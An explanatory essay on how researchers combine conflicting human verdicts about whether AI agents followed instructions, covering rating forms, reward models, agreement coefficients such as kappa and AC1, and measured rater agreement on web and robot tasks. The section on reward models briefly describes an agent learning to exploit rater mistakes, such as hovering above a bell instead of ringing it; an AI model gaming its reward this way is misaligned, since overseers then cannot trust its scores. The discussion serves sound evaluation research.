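# Combining human raters' conflicting verdicts on whether an agent followed an instruction

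## What is a rater asked to judge?

People give instructions in ordinary language to household robots, characters in simulated worlds and software agents that operate a web browser. To measure how well an agent follows instructions, researchers record its attempts and have people judge them. An episode is one recorded attempt at one instruction, a rater is a person who judges it, and a verdict is the rater's answer. Two raters who watch the same episode often give different verdicts, which then have to be combined into a single result. The method of combining them matters because the result determines the agent's score and, where researchers train on verdicts, influences what the agent learns to do.

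A typical episode takes place in the Playhouse, a simulated three-dimensional house that the AI laboratory DeepMind built for research. A person, the "setter", makes a request, and an agent, the "solver", tries to carry it out. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) shows an episode in which the setter asks for a tissue roll to be put in the bath tub. Six people watched the recording and marked the moments that mattered. They gave positive marks for picking up the right object and putting it in the right place, and a negative mark for dropping it on the floor. Most of the dataset's 364,690 episodes had only one rater, so nobody knows whether a second person would have agreed with those ratings.

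### Why not leave it to a program?

The simulator stores the position of every object, so a few lines of code could test whether the tissue roll is inside the tub.

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind built six "scripted probe tasks" for *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), each pairing a templated request such as "Pick up the X" with code that returns success or failure. As a baseline, they had people play the tasks without telling them whether they had succeeded. The tasks involved little more than picking up toys, placing them and answering simple questions, but the players scored well short of perfect in some cases, partly because their sense of when they had finished did not always match the condition in the code.

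The same team's *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) attributes the difficulty to arbitrary thresholds. For a "lift" task, the programmer must choose how high an object has to rise before it counts as lifted, and whether that height should depend on the object. For a question like "what are you looking at right now", it is hard to see what condition a programmer could write.

Programmed checks remain the standard way to score robots in simulation, but they make mistakes. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 142 tasks in three robot simulators. A language model compared each instruction with the checker's code, guessed where they would disagree, and staged that situation in the simulator. The audit found 61 defects. Forty were false successes, where the code passes an attempt that does not fulfil the instruction. For example, one check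 passed a robot that was told to shake a bottle but only lifted it three centimetres. The other 21 were false failures, where the code rejects an attempt that does fulfil the instruction. In one case, a robot placed a stapler on its mat as instructed, but the code rejected the attempt because the stapler was five degrees askew.

The faulty checks could distort results on single tasks much more than overall results. When Song and colleagues repaired the checks and re-scored the same episodes, at most 9.1% of any robot model's verdicts changed, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. But one model's success rate at ringing a bell fell from 95% to 20%, because in most of its "successes" the gripper had stopped in the air above the bell. Two human annotators confirmed all 61 defects, though this is weaker evidence of human agreement than it sounds, because the audit only counted cases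 that were plain from the pictures.

One response is to replace the yes-or-no verdict with a distance. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) describes a tool that measures by how much a robot met or missed each requirement, which separates a near miss from a large one. A person still has to set the threshold from which the tool measures.

Software has the same gap. Benchmarks for coding agents usually run automated tests on the agent's patch. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluator METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 patches by models from 2024 and 2025, and found that the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of those that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem; others worked but were badly written. METR also slipped in patches by human programmers that the projects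 had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of those. So the human verdict is the thing the tests are trying to approximate, and it is itself unsteady. (METR's estimate of "roughly half" already allows for this.)

The 2020 DeepMind paper proposes accepting this unsteadiness. If nobody can write down what a useful response is, a person or a group of people can judge whether a response is useful.

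### The forms a verdict can take

If the agent picks up the tissue roll, drops it in the hallway, picks it up again and puts it in the tub, the verdict a rater records depends on the rating form.

The simplest judgment is whether the agent succeeded or failed. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, raters watched a video and placed one marker, at the first moment of success or of failure. An agent that failed before it succeeded was marked as a failure. If an agent drops the roll before putting it in the tub, a rater who sees the drop as a stumble passes it, and a rater who sees the drop as a failure fails the episode.

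Raters who mark moments of progress and error don't have to make that choice. The six raters of the real tissue-roll episode did this, and my imaginary episode would get a plus, a minus and two more pluses. Raters in that project left about 14 marks on each five-minute recording. The marks record both the drop and the recovery, but the raters decide which moments to mark.

A rubric removes that freedom by listing the criteria in advance. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) used one with yes-or-no questions about each stage of a task in which robots flip a pancake and serve it on a plate. One robot model succeeded overall in only 4 of 23 attempts, but its rubric answers showed that it had flipped the pancake all 23 times and then mostly failed to pick it up.

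The last form is a preference, where the rater sees two episodes and picks the better one without having to say how good either is in absolute terms. This works well for text, since a language model can answer the same prompt twice. Two five-minute stretches in a simulated house, each with its own rooms and requests, are much harder to compare, and a physical robot that has already moved the furniture cannot easily start again from the same place. To get around this, DeepMind treated a mark as a preference between moments of one episode, so a plus between two points in time means that the rater prefers the later one. The section on reward models explains how such preferences become a numerical score.

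### Outcome and process

Raters can fill in the same form and still be answering different questions. Suppose an agent is asked to buy a product online. It finds the right product, but when it tries to add it to the cart, it is sent to a login page and has no password. Raters may disagree about whether the agent succeeded because they understand the question differently.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, answer with two verdicts. The outcome verdict is a yes or no to the question "would a reasonable user consider the task done?", and here it is no, because the user has no product. The process verdict concerns how well the agent acted given what it faced, and here it is full marks. In their scheme it comes from a rubric:

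$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{k} \text{points earned on criterion } k}{\sum_{k} \text{points available on criterion } k}$$

The sums include only criteria that apply. If the instruction was to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic, only one of the two purchases counts. An agent loses no process points for login walls, sold-out stock or closed businesses. It does lose them for picking the wrong product, giving up after one try or falsely claiming success. An agent that buys the product but adds an unrequested warranty loses some process points and nearly always fails on outcome.

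The choice of question can change a score a lot. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, Rosset and colleagues' automated verifier gave an agent running on GPT-5 a process success rate of 63.5% and an outcome success rate of 39.9%. Those verdicts came from a model, but human raters could split in much the same way, without anyone making a mistake, if half judged process and half judged outcome. Here too, the team used an arbitrary cutoff: to get a yes or no on process from its human annotators, it counted a rubric score of 0.8 or more as a success.

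That separation also assumes that everyone knows where the task ends. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe three of their team watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. After the ice went in, the robot hovered for a few seconds, put the cup on the table and knocked it over. Two of the three called this a failure and one a success. They may have disagreed about whether to judge outcome or process, or about whether putting the cup back was part of the task. The paper advises writing out the full success criteria beforehand, including what should happen to the cup. It recommends that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and somebody else apply them, since a second person is more likely to notice gaps.

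### The person who asked and the person who watches

Written criteria get all the raters to answer the same question, but it may not be the question the person who gave the instruction had in mind. In an episode from *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, a setter looks at a red toy aeroplane and asks the solver, another human, to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver lifts a blue keyboard, which is also next to the table. The researchers count this as a success, and it does fit the wording of the instruction, but the setter was presumably thinking of the aeroplane.

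An onlooker who sees only the recording has to infer what the setter meant by an instruction, whereas the setter already knows. In DeepMind's 2022 work, the setters judged the agent live after each interaction. In the 2020 work, the setter only decided when to end the episode, and other people rated the recording later. You therefore can't tell from the word "interactive" in a paper who judged the agent.

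Onlookers can evaluate agents faster than live setters, because they can skip through a video and nobody has to invent requests and wait for the agent to act. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, this cut the human hours needed to evaluate an agent more than sixfold. Across the agents the team had trained, success rates from onlookers had a rank correlation of 0.81 with success rates from live setters (1 would mean the same order), compared with 0.64 for the scripted checks. These correlations compare averages over many episodes, however, and two groups can rank agents alike while disagreeing about many individual attempts. Setters are also an imperfect standard, since the team noticed that people drift towards easier requests when the agent is less competent, which inflates the success rates of less competent agents.

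A little evidence suggests that knowing the need behind a request helps a rater judge the result. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) has a language model play a user with a detailed need and then rate the agent's work against it, while two human annotators and a separate automated judge rate the same work from outside the conversation. The simulated user's rating was better than the automated judge's at telling successful results from failed ones. I would not rely on this heavily, since the simulated user is a model and may not behave like a person with a real need.

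### Scoring and training

Verdicts have two uses, and the simpler is scoring agents. An agent's success rate is the share of its episodes that received a success verdict, and researchers rank agents by this rate. Raters' careless mistakes tend to have little effect on the ranking if they affect all agents alike.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make whatever led to high reward more likely. In a board game, the rules determine who has won, so they also determine the reward. No such rule exists for the instruction "set a cup down near you". A person could supply the reward by watching each attempt, but training takes far more attempts than anyone can watch. Researchers therefore collect raters' verdicts on a sample of attempts and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then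 scores the agent's new attempts.

DeepMind's reward model assigned a value $U(x_t)$ to everything that had happened in the episode up to time $t$, and the agent's reward at each step was the change in that value:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

The rewards over an episode sum to the final value minus the starting value. The agent loses reward when it drops the tissue roll and can regain it by recovering the roll. The agent learned to imitate people before it was trained with reinforcement learning. Without that first step, a beginner that succeeds once in a thousand tries would leave raters marking about a thousand failures before they saw a success. Live setters then judged the trained agent successful 89% of the time, which was 93% of the rate for human solvers.

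The same problem arises with physical robots, at higher cost. According to *RoboReward* (2026), rewards for real robots usually come from either laborious human labelling or brittle hand-written objectives. Its learned reward model improved a robot's training more than an existing general-purpose model did, but less than rewards that people supplied directly.

An agent in training learns to do whatever the reward model rewards, even when the reward is a mistake. If raters tend to pass a gripper that hovers just above the bell, the agent will learn to hover, and raters with the same habit will then give it a good score.

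### Notation

Let $i$ stand for an episode and $j$ for a rater. Rater $j$'s verdict on episode $i$ is $y_{ij}$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If $n_i$ raters judged the episode, the share who called it a success is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j} y_{ij}$$

where the sum runs over those $n_i$ raters. Suppose five out of six pass the tissue-roll episode. Then $p_i$ is about 0.83, a majority vote accepts it as a success, and a rule that demands unanimity accepts no verdict at all. With a single rater $p_i$ can only be 0 or 1, and any disagreement stays out of sight.

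The true verdict on episode $i$ is $z_i$, also 0 or 1. Nobody observes it directly except on reference episodes, which the researchers judge in advance and mix in with the others to check the raters. Outcome and process each have their own $z_i$, as in the login wall example.

Most methods for combining verdicts assume that $z_i$ exists. The 2020 DeepMind paper gives two reasons why its raters differed, but does not try to separate them. One is inattention or misreading, and the other is real ambiguity, such as whether an object is close enough to count as "near". A rater who looked away as the roll went into the tub got $z_i$ wrong. But two raters may both see clearly that a cup has come to rest a metre from the setter and still disagree about whether it is "near", and until somebody fixes a distance, there is no $z_i$ for either of them to get wrong.

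## How is agreement between raters measured?

Two raters who slip and two raters who read "near" differently leave the same trace in the data: verdicts that do not match. The simplest measure of disagreement counts the mismatches. If two raters judge the same $N$ episodes, their agreement rate $P_o$ (the "o" is for "observed") is

$$P_o = \frac{\text{episodes both pass} + \text{episodes both fail}}{N}$$

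Raters can reach a high agreement rate without watching the recordings. If two raters each pass 89% of episodes at random, they both pass an episode about 79% of the time (0.89 × 0.89) and both fail it about 1% of the time, so they agree on about 80% of episodes.

In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient, kappa, that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = s_1 s_2 + (1-s_1)(1-s_2)$$

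Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares of episodes that each rater passes, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the raters kept those shares but gave their verdicts without regard to the episode. The denominator is the largest possible agreement above chance, and kappa is the fraction of it that the raters achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative if the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

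### Two batches with the same agreement rate

Suppose two raters judge 100 attempts at a task the agent completes about half the time, and 100 attempts at a task it nearly always fails.

| | Half successes | Mostly failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both say success | 40 | 2 |
| Both say failure | 40 | 78 |
| Only the first rater says success | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second rater says success | 10 | 10 |
| Each rater's success rate | 50% | 12% |
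| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 78.9% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

In the half-success batch, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. In the failure-heavy batch, chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.789. The raters' agreement exceeds that by only 0.011 out of a possible 0.211, so kappa is 0.011 / 0.211 = 0.05.

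The low number reflects a real difference between the batches. When one rater passes an episode, the other also passes it 40 times out of 50 in the half-success batch but only 2 times out of 12 in the failure-heavy batch. The 80% agreement in that batch comes almost entirely from failures, and the raters have shown little or no ability to pick out the same successes.

Kappa can be lower on the failure-heavy batch even if the raters judged it just as carefully. Suppose two raters each judge any episode correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of episodes however often the agent succeeds. If half of the attempts are successes, their kappa is 0.64; if 5% are, it is 0.25. They are equally accurate in both cases, but a success verdict is much less reliable when successes are rare. At 5%, about two thirds of the episodes each rater passes are actually failures.

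So kappa depends on the agent as well as on the raters, and comparing kappas for a strong and a weak agent partly compares their success rates. The agreement rate can even rise while kappa falls, as in a case described in the section on replacing raters with models. The University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* suggests balancing successes and failures when the episodes in an agreement study can be chosen. That gives kappa a wider possible range, but the result then describes the balanced sample, and kappa on the everyday mix will usually be lower.

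### More raters, and missing verdicts

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two specific people who rate the same episodes. Projects with more raters can average it over every pair, but in their survey of agreement measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) prefer coefficients designed for several raters.

The best known is Fleiss's kappa. It requires the same number of verdicts, $n$, on every episode, though different people may give them. If $a_i$ raters pass episode $i$ and $b_i$ fail it, the agreement on that episode is the share of rater pairs that match:

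$$A_i = \frac{a_i(a_i-1) + b_i(b_i-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For a tissue-roll episode that five raters pass and one fails, $A_i$ is 20/30, or 0.67. The average of $A_i$ over all episodes replaces $P_o$, and chance agreement becomes $P_e = \bar p^2 + (1-\bar p)^2$, where $\bar p$ is the share of all verdicts that are successes. The rest of the formula is unchanged.

Despite its name, Fleiss's kappa extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi, which pools everyone's verdicts to estimate chance agreement, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own pass rate. The difference matters when one rater is more lenient. Suppose that in the failure-heavy batch all 20 disagreements went the same way, so one rater passed 22 episodes and the other passed 2. Cohen's kappa rises from 0.05 to 0.13, which looks perverse, while Fleiss's stays at 0.05. Artstein and Poesio think the choice should depend on whether "chance"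 means chance agreement between these two people or between any two raters like them. Agent evaluations usually need the pooled version because different raters may judge later episodes.

Krippendorff's alpha also pools the verdicts, and it copes with gaps. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For yes-or-no verdicts, $D_o$ is the share of rater pairs that differ on an episode, averaged over episodes weighted by their number of verdicts. $D_e$ is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the pool differ. Suppose three raters give these verdicts on five episodes: pass, pass, pass; pass, fail; fail, fail; fail, fail, fail; and a single pass from one rater. The last episode drops out because it has no second verdict to compare. That leaves ten verdicts, four of them passes. Only the second episode contains disagreement, and it has two of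 the ten verdicts, so $D_o$ is 2/10. $D_e$ is 2 × 4 × 6 / (10 × 9), or 0.53, and alpha is 0.63.

Dropping episodes that have only one verdict can remove nearly all the data. Most episodes in DeepMind's Playhouse dataset had only one rater, so alpha would describe the whole dataset only if the episodes with several raters were a representative sample.

Alpha can also handle graded scores, because its formula lets researchers define the distance between any two scores. Rubric scores of 0.75 and 0.80 can then count as a small disagreement rather than a complete one. Cohen published a weighted version of kappa for the same purpose. Artstein and Poesio warn that different distances give different alphas on the same data, which makes the value harder to interpret.

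### The argument over chance

The low kappa in the failure-heavy batch is an example of a well-known problem, usually called the "kappa paradox". In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had assigned individual patients or whole communities to treatments. Kappa was 0.04, although the reported agreement was 84%. That figure seems to be the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed; counted in pairs, as Fleiss does, agreement was 89%. The paper concludes that it might always be appropriate to use an alternative coefficient, AC1, which was 0.88 for the same ratings.

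AC1 is the work of the statistician K. L. Gwet, whose objection to kappa goes deeper than awkward results. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, argues that Cohen's $P_e$ is a probability of agreement only if the two raters judge independently of each other. Raters who watch the same video and mostly agree are plainly not doing that, so it is unclear what Cohen is subtracting. Gwet assumes instead that raters guess on some hard cases, by tossing a fair coin, and that guessing is more common the closer the overall split is to even. This keeps kappa's formula but changes chance agreement to

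$$P_e = 2\bar p(1-\bar p)$$

On the half-success batch AC1 is 0.60, the same as kappa. On the failure-heavy batch it is 0.75.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is the probability that two independent raters with the same success rate disagree. As a result, at a constant agreement rate, AC1 rises as successes get rarer, even though high agreement is then easier to reach by chance. AC1 also isn't zero when raters guess. Two people who pass 12% of episodes at random would have an AC1 of about 0.73, just below the 0.75 in the table's failure-heavy batch. Vach and Gerke also construct a case in which two raters each pass 90% of cases and disagree as often as those shares allow, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76.

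That seems to rule out using AC1 to show that raters can recognise a rare success. In the study by Zec and colleagues, for example, one of the three evaluators put all 57 trials in the "individual" category. An evaluator who always gives the same answer may be right nearly every time, but provides no evidence that they can tell the two kinds of trial apart, and a kappa near zero reflects this. Gwet's doubt about what $P_e$ means still stands, however, and Vach and Gerke leave open that AC1 might be useful with its own interpretation scale.

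A simpler alternative, the G-index, sets chance agreement at one half for two categories. It equals $2P_o - 1$, so it is 0.60 for both batches and adds no information beyond the agreement rate. With $q$ categories, chance agreement becomes $1/q$, so adding an "unsure" button that nobody presses raises the score for the same verdicts to 0.70. Gwet replies that padding a form with dummy categories is malpractice, not a fault of the coefficient. But a form may have a rarely used "unsure" button for legitimate reasons.

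A coefficient cannot replace the counts. From the four counts at the top of each column of the table, readers can calculate any of these measures and see whether the raters agree about successes or only about failures.

### Where "substantial" comes from

Papers often describe kappa in words, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch introduced these labels in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977) to describe agreement consistently in a worked example. In it, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients into four grades from certain multiple sclerosis to none. Landis and Koch call the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for that example. They give no evidence that a kappa of 0.61 is good enough for any purpose. Even in their example, kappa for the 149 Winnipeg patients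 works out at 0.208, which falls between the end of "slight" (0.20) and the start of "fair" (0.21).

The same kappa can get different labels on different scales. AgreeStat's *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, another chapter of Gwet's handbook, compares several. A kappa of 0.62 is "substantial" to Landis and Koch, "good" on Altman's scale and "intermediate to good" on Fleiss's. Content analysis, where researchers sort texts into categories, has stricter standards. According to Poesio and Vieira (1997), in *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use*, researchers in that field consider values above 0.8 good and values from 0.68 to 0.8 enough for tentative conclusions, so 0.62 would not support even those.

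The labels also don't reflect sample size. By the usual large-sample formula, the 95% interval around the half-success batch's 0.60 runs from about 0.44 to 0.76, which covers most of "moderate" and most of "substantial". Smaller samples leave more uncertainty. According to Gwet's chapter, a coefficient of 0.50 from two raters, two categories and ten cases is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Two raters who chose their verdicts by tossing coins would agree on at least eight of ten episodes about one time in 18.

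Using a different coefficient can also change the label. In Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues' *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the same verdicts showed "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. Vach and Gerke say that nobody should apply the Landis and Koch bands to AC1 at all. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* advises that it is more useful to ask what the verdicts are for than which band a number falls in. Agreement that is good enough to rank two very different agents may be too low to decide whether a particular episode should earn a reward.

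### Agreement with the majority

Some papers report how often raters agree with the majority verdict of their own group. Each rater's own verdict counts toward that majority, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy against an independent answer.

Let three raters toss coins. Of the eight equally likely outcomes, two are unanimous, and then all three match the majority. The other six are two-to-one splits, and then two of the three match it. The average is

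$$\tfrac{2}{8}\times 1 + \tfrac{6}{8}\times\tfrac{2}{3} = 0.75$$

Three raters who guess at random, with pass and fail equally likely, would match their own majority 75% of the time. This chance rate falls slowly as the group grows, to 69% with five raters and 66% with seven, because each rater's own vote decides the majority less often. It rises when verdicts lean one way, so three raters who each mark a random 88% of episodes as failures would match their own majority 89% of the time.

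With three raters and yes-or-no verdicts, a reader can undo the inflation exactly. If $M$ is the average agreement with the majority, the agreement rate between pairs of raters is $2M - 1$. A reported 90% therefore means that two raters agree on 80% of episodes, and 75% means they agree on half. Another remedy is to compare each rater with the verdict of the other raters, which gives raters who toss coins an agreement rate of 50%.

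One way to measure agreement is to calculate how often raters match the majority label. Jean Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996) described a study that had scored seven untrained coders this way. Carletta argued that researchers should use kappa instead, because chance affects all such percentages. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), which classifies language models' refusals of requests, still computes the average share of its annotators who chose the majority label, alongside kappa and alpha.

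### Agreement and accuracy

None of these measures uses the true verdict $z_i$. If a robot's gripper stops just above the bell and the camera angle hides the gap, every rater may pass the episode, and kappa will count their shared mistake as agreement. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

The rate at which two raters agree limits how accurate they can be on average. When they give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on an episode that has a true answer, exactly one of them is wrong. Raters who disagree on 20% of such episodes therefore cannot average more than 90% accuracy. Their average could be as low as 10%, because they could both be wrong on every episode where they agree.

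Accuracy has to be measured separately from agreement, on reference episodes. Each rater needs one score for the share of true successes they pass and another for the share of true failures they fail. With a single overall score, a rater who fails everything would score 90% if 90 of 100 reference episodes were failures.

The figure is also only as reliable as the reference it is measured against. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their projects had once accepted. Those rejections were errors only if the original acceptances were right. If the projects had since raised their standards, some of the rejections were correct and the reference was out of date.

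### The same rater twice

Raters may also disagree with themselves. To measure this, researchers show a rater the same episodes again after an interval, without the earlier verdicts, and compute the agreement rate or kappa between the two sets of verdicts. Medical researchers do this routinely. The three readers in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* (2024) each interpreted their scans of hip and knee prostheses twice.

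This within-rater consistency helps separate carelessness from real differences of opinion, which the agreement rate mixes together. Suppose two raters each repeat their own verdict on 90% of episodes. If they also agree with each other on about 90%, random slips could explain all of their disagreement. If they agree on only 70%, slips alone cannot explain it, and they are probably applying different standards, for example on whether an agent that drops the tissue roll and recovers it has succeeded.

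The interval between a rater's two verdicts on the same case has to be long enough for the rater to forget the first, since remembering it makes the rater look more consistent. If the interval is too long, the rater's standards may have changed, and differences between the two verdicts then reflect that change as well as slips.

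## How often do raters disagree, and over what?

When two people judge the same agent episodes, they disagree on between one in ten and nearly one in three of them. Few teams have measured this. Most of those used a few hundred episodes or fewer, and the teams asked their raters different questions.

### Early figures from a simulated house

The oldest figures come from *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind, 2020), in which people watched recordings of human solvers in a simulated house. The raters' verdicts matched the majority verdict on the episode 87.56% of the time, with a tie counted as a failure. Two raters agreed with each other less often, on about 75% of episodes if two or three people rated each one, and on between 75% and 87.56% if more people did.

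By 2022 the team was also mixing reference episodes into the raters' work. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that raters reached close to 90% balanced accuracy on them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true successes that raters pass and the share of true failures that they fail. At 90%, two raters who err independently would agree on 82% of episodes, which fits the 2020 figure.

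The team concluded that rating errors add little variance to its results. That seems right for ranking agents, since the team scored each one on 1,600 attempts. But a rater still has about a one in ten chance of misjudging any single episode. Rating errors also narrow the range of scores. If raters misjudge 10% of successes and 10% of failures, an agent that always succeeds scores 90% and an agent that always fails scores 10%. The hardest cases may also be missing from the reference episodes, since each of those needed a settled verdict.

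Scores from live judging were less steady, varying between the people who gave the instructions and from one session to the next for the same person. Some of that variation probably came from the requests, since people made up their own.

### Web tasks

Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft ran the most detailed recent measurement. They hired raters through the company Browserbase to judge 106 attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent, at tasks from the benchmark Online-Mind2Web. The raters first practised on ten episodes with known answers. For the real episodes, they saw the instruction, the rubric criteria without scores, and the recording. They then gave an outcome verdict, a process verdict and a rubric score, without seeing anyone else's.

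Of the 103 tasks with two raters, the raters disagreed on the outcome of 21 (79.6% agreement, kappa 0.57). They disagreed on process for 28 tasks (72.8% agreement, kappa 0.45). When verdicts were taken from the rubric scores, using the team's cutoff of 0.8, they disagreed on 32 tasks (68.9% agreement, kappa 0.36).

The cutoff probably explains some of the disagreement under the rubric. The two raters' scores differed by 0.21 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so they often had a similar view of an attempt. But a cutoff of 0.8 turns scores of 0.75 and 0.85 into opposite verdicts.

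Rosset and colleagues think these numbers confirm that process is more subjective than outcome. That is plausible, because deciding whether each step was reasonable takes more judgment than deciding whether the user got the product. But the evidence is thin, since raters disagreed on only seven more episodes over process than over outcome, and the 95% intervals around the kappas overlap widely (about 0.41 to 0.73 for outcome and 0.28 to 0.62 for process, by the usual large-sample formula). The disagreement on outcomes is harder to dismiss, because the raters had practised and had the same criteria in front of them, yet still split on one outcome in five.

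Specialists can agree more often with one another. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 attempts at web tasks by agents built on four language models, and six web-agent researchers judged whether each attempt had succeeded. A second person also judged one agent's attempts at tasks from WebArena, a set of self-hosted copies of ordinary websites, and the two verdicts matched 89.3% of the time. The experts passed about 42% of that agent's WebArena attempts, which puts chance agreement near 51% and kappa at about 0.78.

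That figure deserves some caution. It comes from 100 WebArena tasks, and so from at most about 100 episodes, all by an agent running on GPT-4o. The team did not repeat the check on its four other sources of tasks, which include specialised office software and pages where the agent has to interpret pictures. The raters also worked in the same field and discussed their disagreements until they had a clear answer, which would tend to make their standards more alike.

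Rosset and colleagues later had their own expert review 30 random attempts that Lù and colleagues' raters had passed, leaving out any where the agent had run out of steps. The expert rejected 8 of them. In one, the instruction was to open the item on a page "whose image is a desktop screenshot", but the agent opened a mattress listing whose picture was a phone screenshot.

Eight rejections out of 30 is more than the 89.3% agreement would suggest. If the second rater's disagreements ran equally in both directions, that rater would have rejected about one in eight of the first rater's successes, whereas Rosset's expert rejected about one in four. With only 30 episodes, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%, so the gap may be partly luck. The two teams of specialists may also have different standards for success, which agreement within one team would not show. Rosset and colleagues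 call the eight verdicts false positives, but they are false by that team's guidelines, and nobody has asked the original raters about the objections. The expert also reviewed only successes, so the review could not find episodes that the original raters had failed too harshly.

### Robot videos

In *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), three people watched pairs of simulated videos in which two robot models attempted the same task. They picked the model that did better, instead of passing or failing each one, and weighed smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force. They could not call a tie. All three agreed on 78.5% of 200 pairs from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, and on 80.0% of another 200 pairs from a simulator that the team had matched to its real two-armed robot.

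Three raters choosing by coin toss would be unanimous 25% of the time, so these raters clearly saw something in common. But 67 of every 200 pairs were easy to judge because one robot had succeeded and the other had failed. If the raters were unanimous on all of those, they were unanimous on only about 68% to 70% of the pairs in which both robots succeeded or both failed. When two robots both fail to get a block out of a box, one may have come closer or they may have done equally badly, but raters had to give an answer either way.

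A study of grading has the highest figure of all. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, had two engineers grade 908 simulated attempts as high, medium or low quality. They report a Cohen's kappa of "85%", and a third person settled the remaining disagreements. (The percentage sign is odd for a kappa. If 85% is really the agreement rate, kappa would be lower.)

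The grading was a process judgment, like the one on which Rosset's web raters reached a kappa of 0.45. One likely reason for the higher agreement here is that Valle and colleagues wrote guidelines beforehand for each of the four tasks, with examples. For moving one object near another, a medium grade allows at most one collision and at most one drop. Two raters can more easily agree on the number of drops than on whether an agent "gave up too early" on a website. But the guidelines leave out some cases. The low grade for the same task mentions more than two drops, so an attempt with exactly two fits neither description neatly.

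The engineers also had an easier job in one respect, because they saw only attempts that a program had already judged successful. Their agreement therefore covers how well the robot did the task, and nobody measured whether they would have agreed on which attempts succeeded.

### Why the figures do not line up

The table's fourth column gives agreement between two raters, converted where a team reported a different measure. The kappas marked "about" are calculated from the reported numbers.

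| Source | What the raters judged | Reported figure | Agreement between two raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* | Success of human solvers | 87.56% match the majority | 75% or more | – |
| Rosset and colleagues | Outcome of 103 web tasks | 79.6% agreement | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Process on the same tasks | 72.8% agreement | 72.8% | 0.45 |
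| Lù and colleagues | Success of one agent on WebArena | 89.3% agreement | 89.3% | about 0.78 |
| Wang and colleagues | Better of two videos, LIBERO | 78.5% unanimous | 86% | about 0.71 |
| Wang and colleagues | Better of two videos, matched simulator | 80.0% unanimous | 87% | about 0.73 |
| Valle and colleagues | Quality grade of 908 successes | kappa of "85%" | – | 0.85 |

Raters agreed more often on LIBERO videos than on web outcomes, although the reported figures are similar, at 78.5% and 79.6%. The web figure is the share of tasks on which two people agreed, while the LIBERO figure is the share on which all three did, which is harder to achieve. Pairs of LIBERO raters agreed 86% of the time.

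The studies are not comparable even on a common scale, because their raters did different tasks. Choosing between two videos involves no fixed standard of success, so raters who disagree about whether a sloppy attempt counts as a success can still agree that it was worse than a clean one. A form with three grades gives raters more ways to differ than a form with two. The choice of episodes matters just as much. Wang and colleagues deliberately balanced their pairs, Valle and colleagues removed every failure, and Rosset and colleagues used whatever episodes a fairly weak agent produced.

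The raters' backgrounds also differed. Rosset's team used contractors who had completed ten practice episodes, while Lù's used researchers who knew the websites and could look up the underlying page when a screenshot wasn't enough. Specialists may be more accurate, or they may only be more similar to one another. These studies can't distinguish the two possibilities because, apart from the 30-episode re-check, no team's raters judged another team's episodes.

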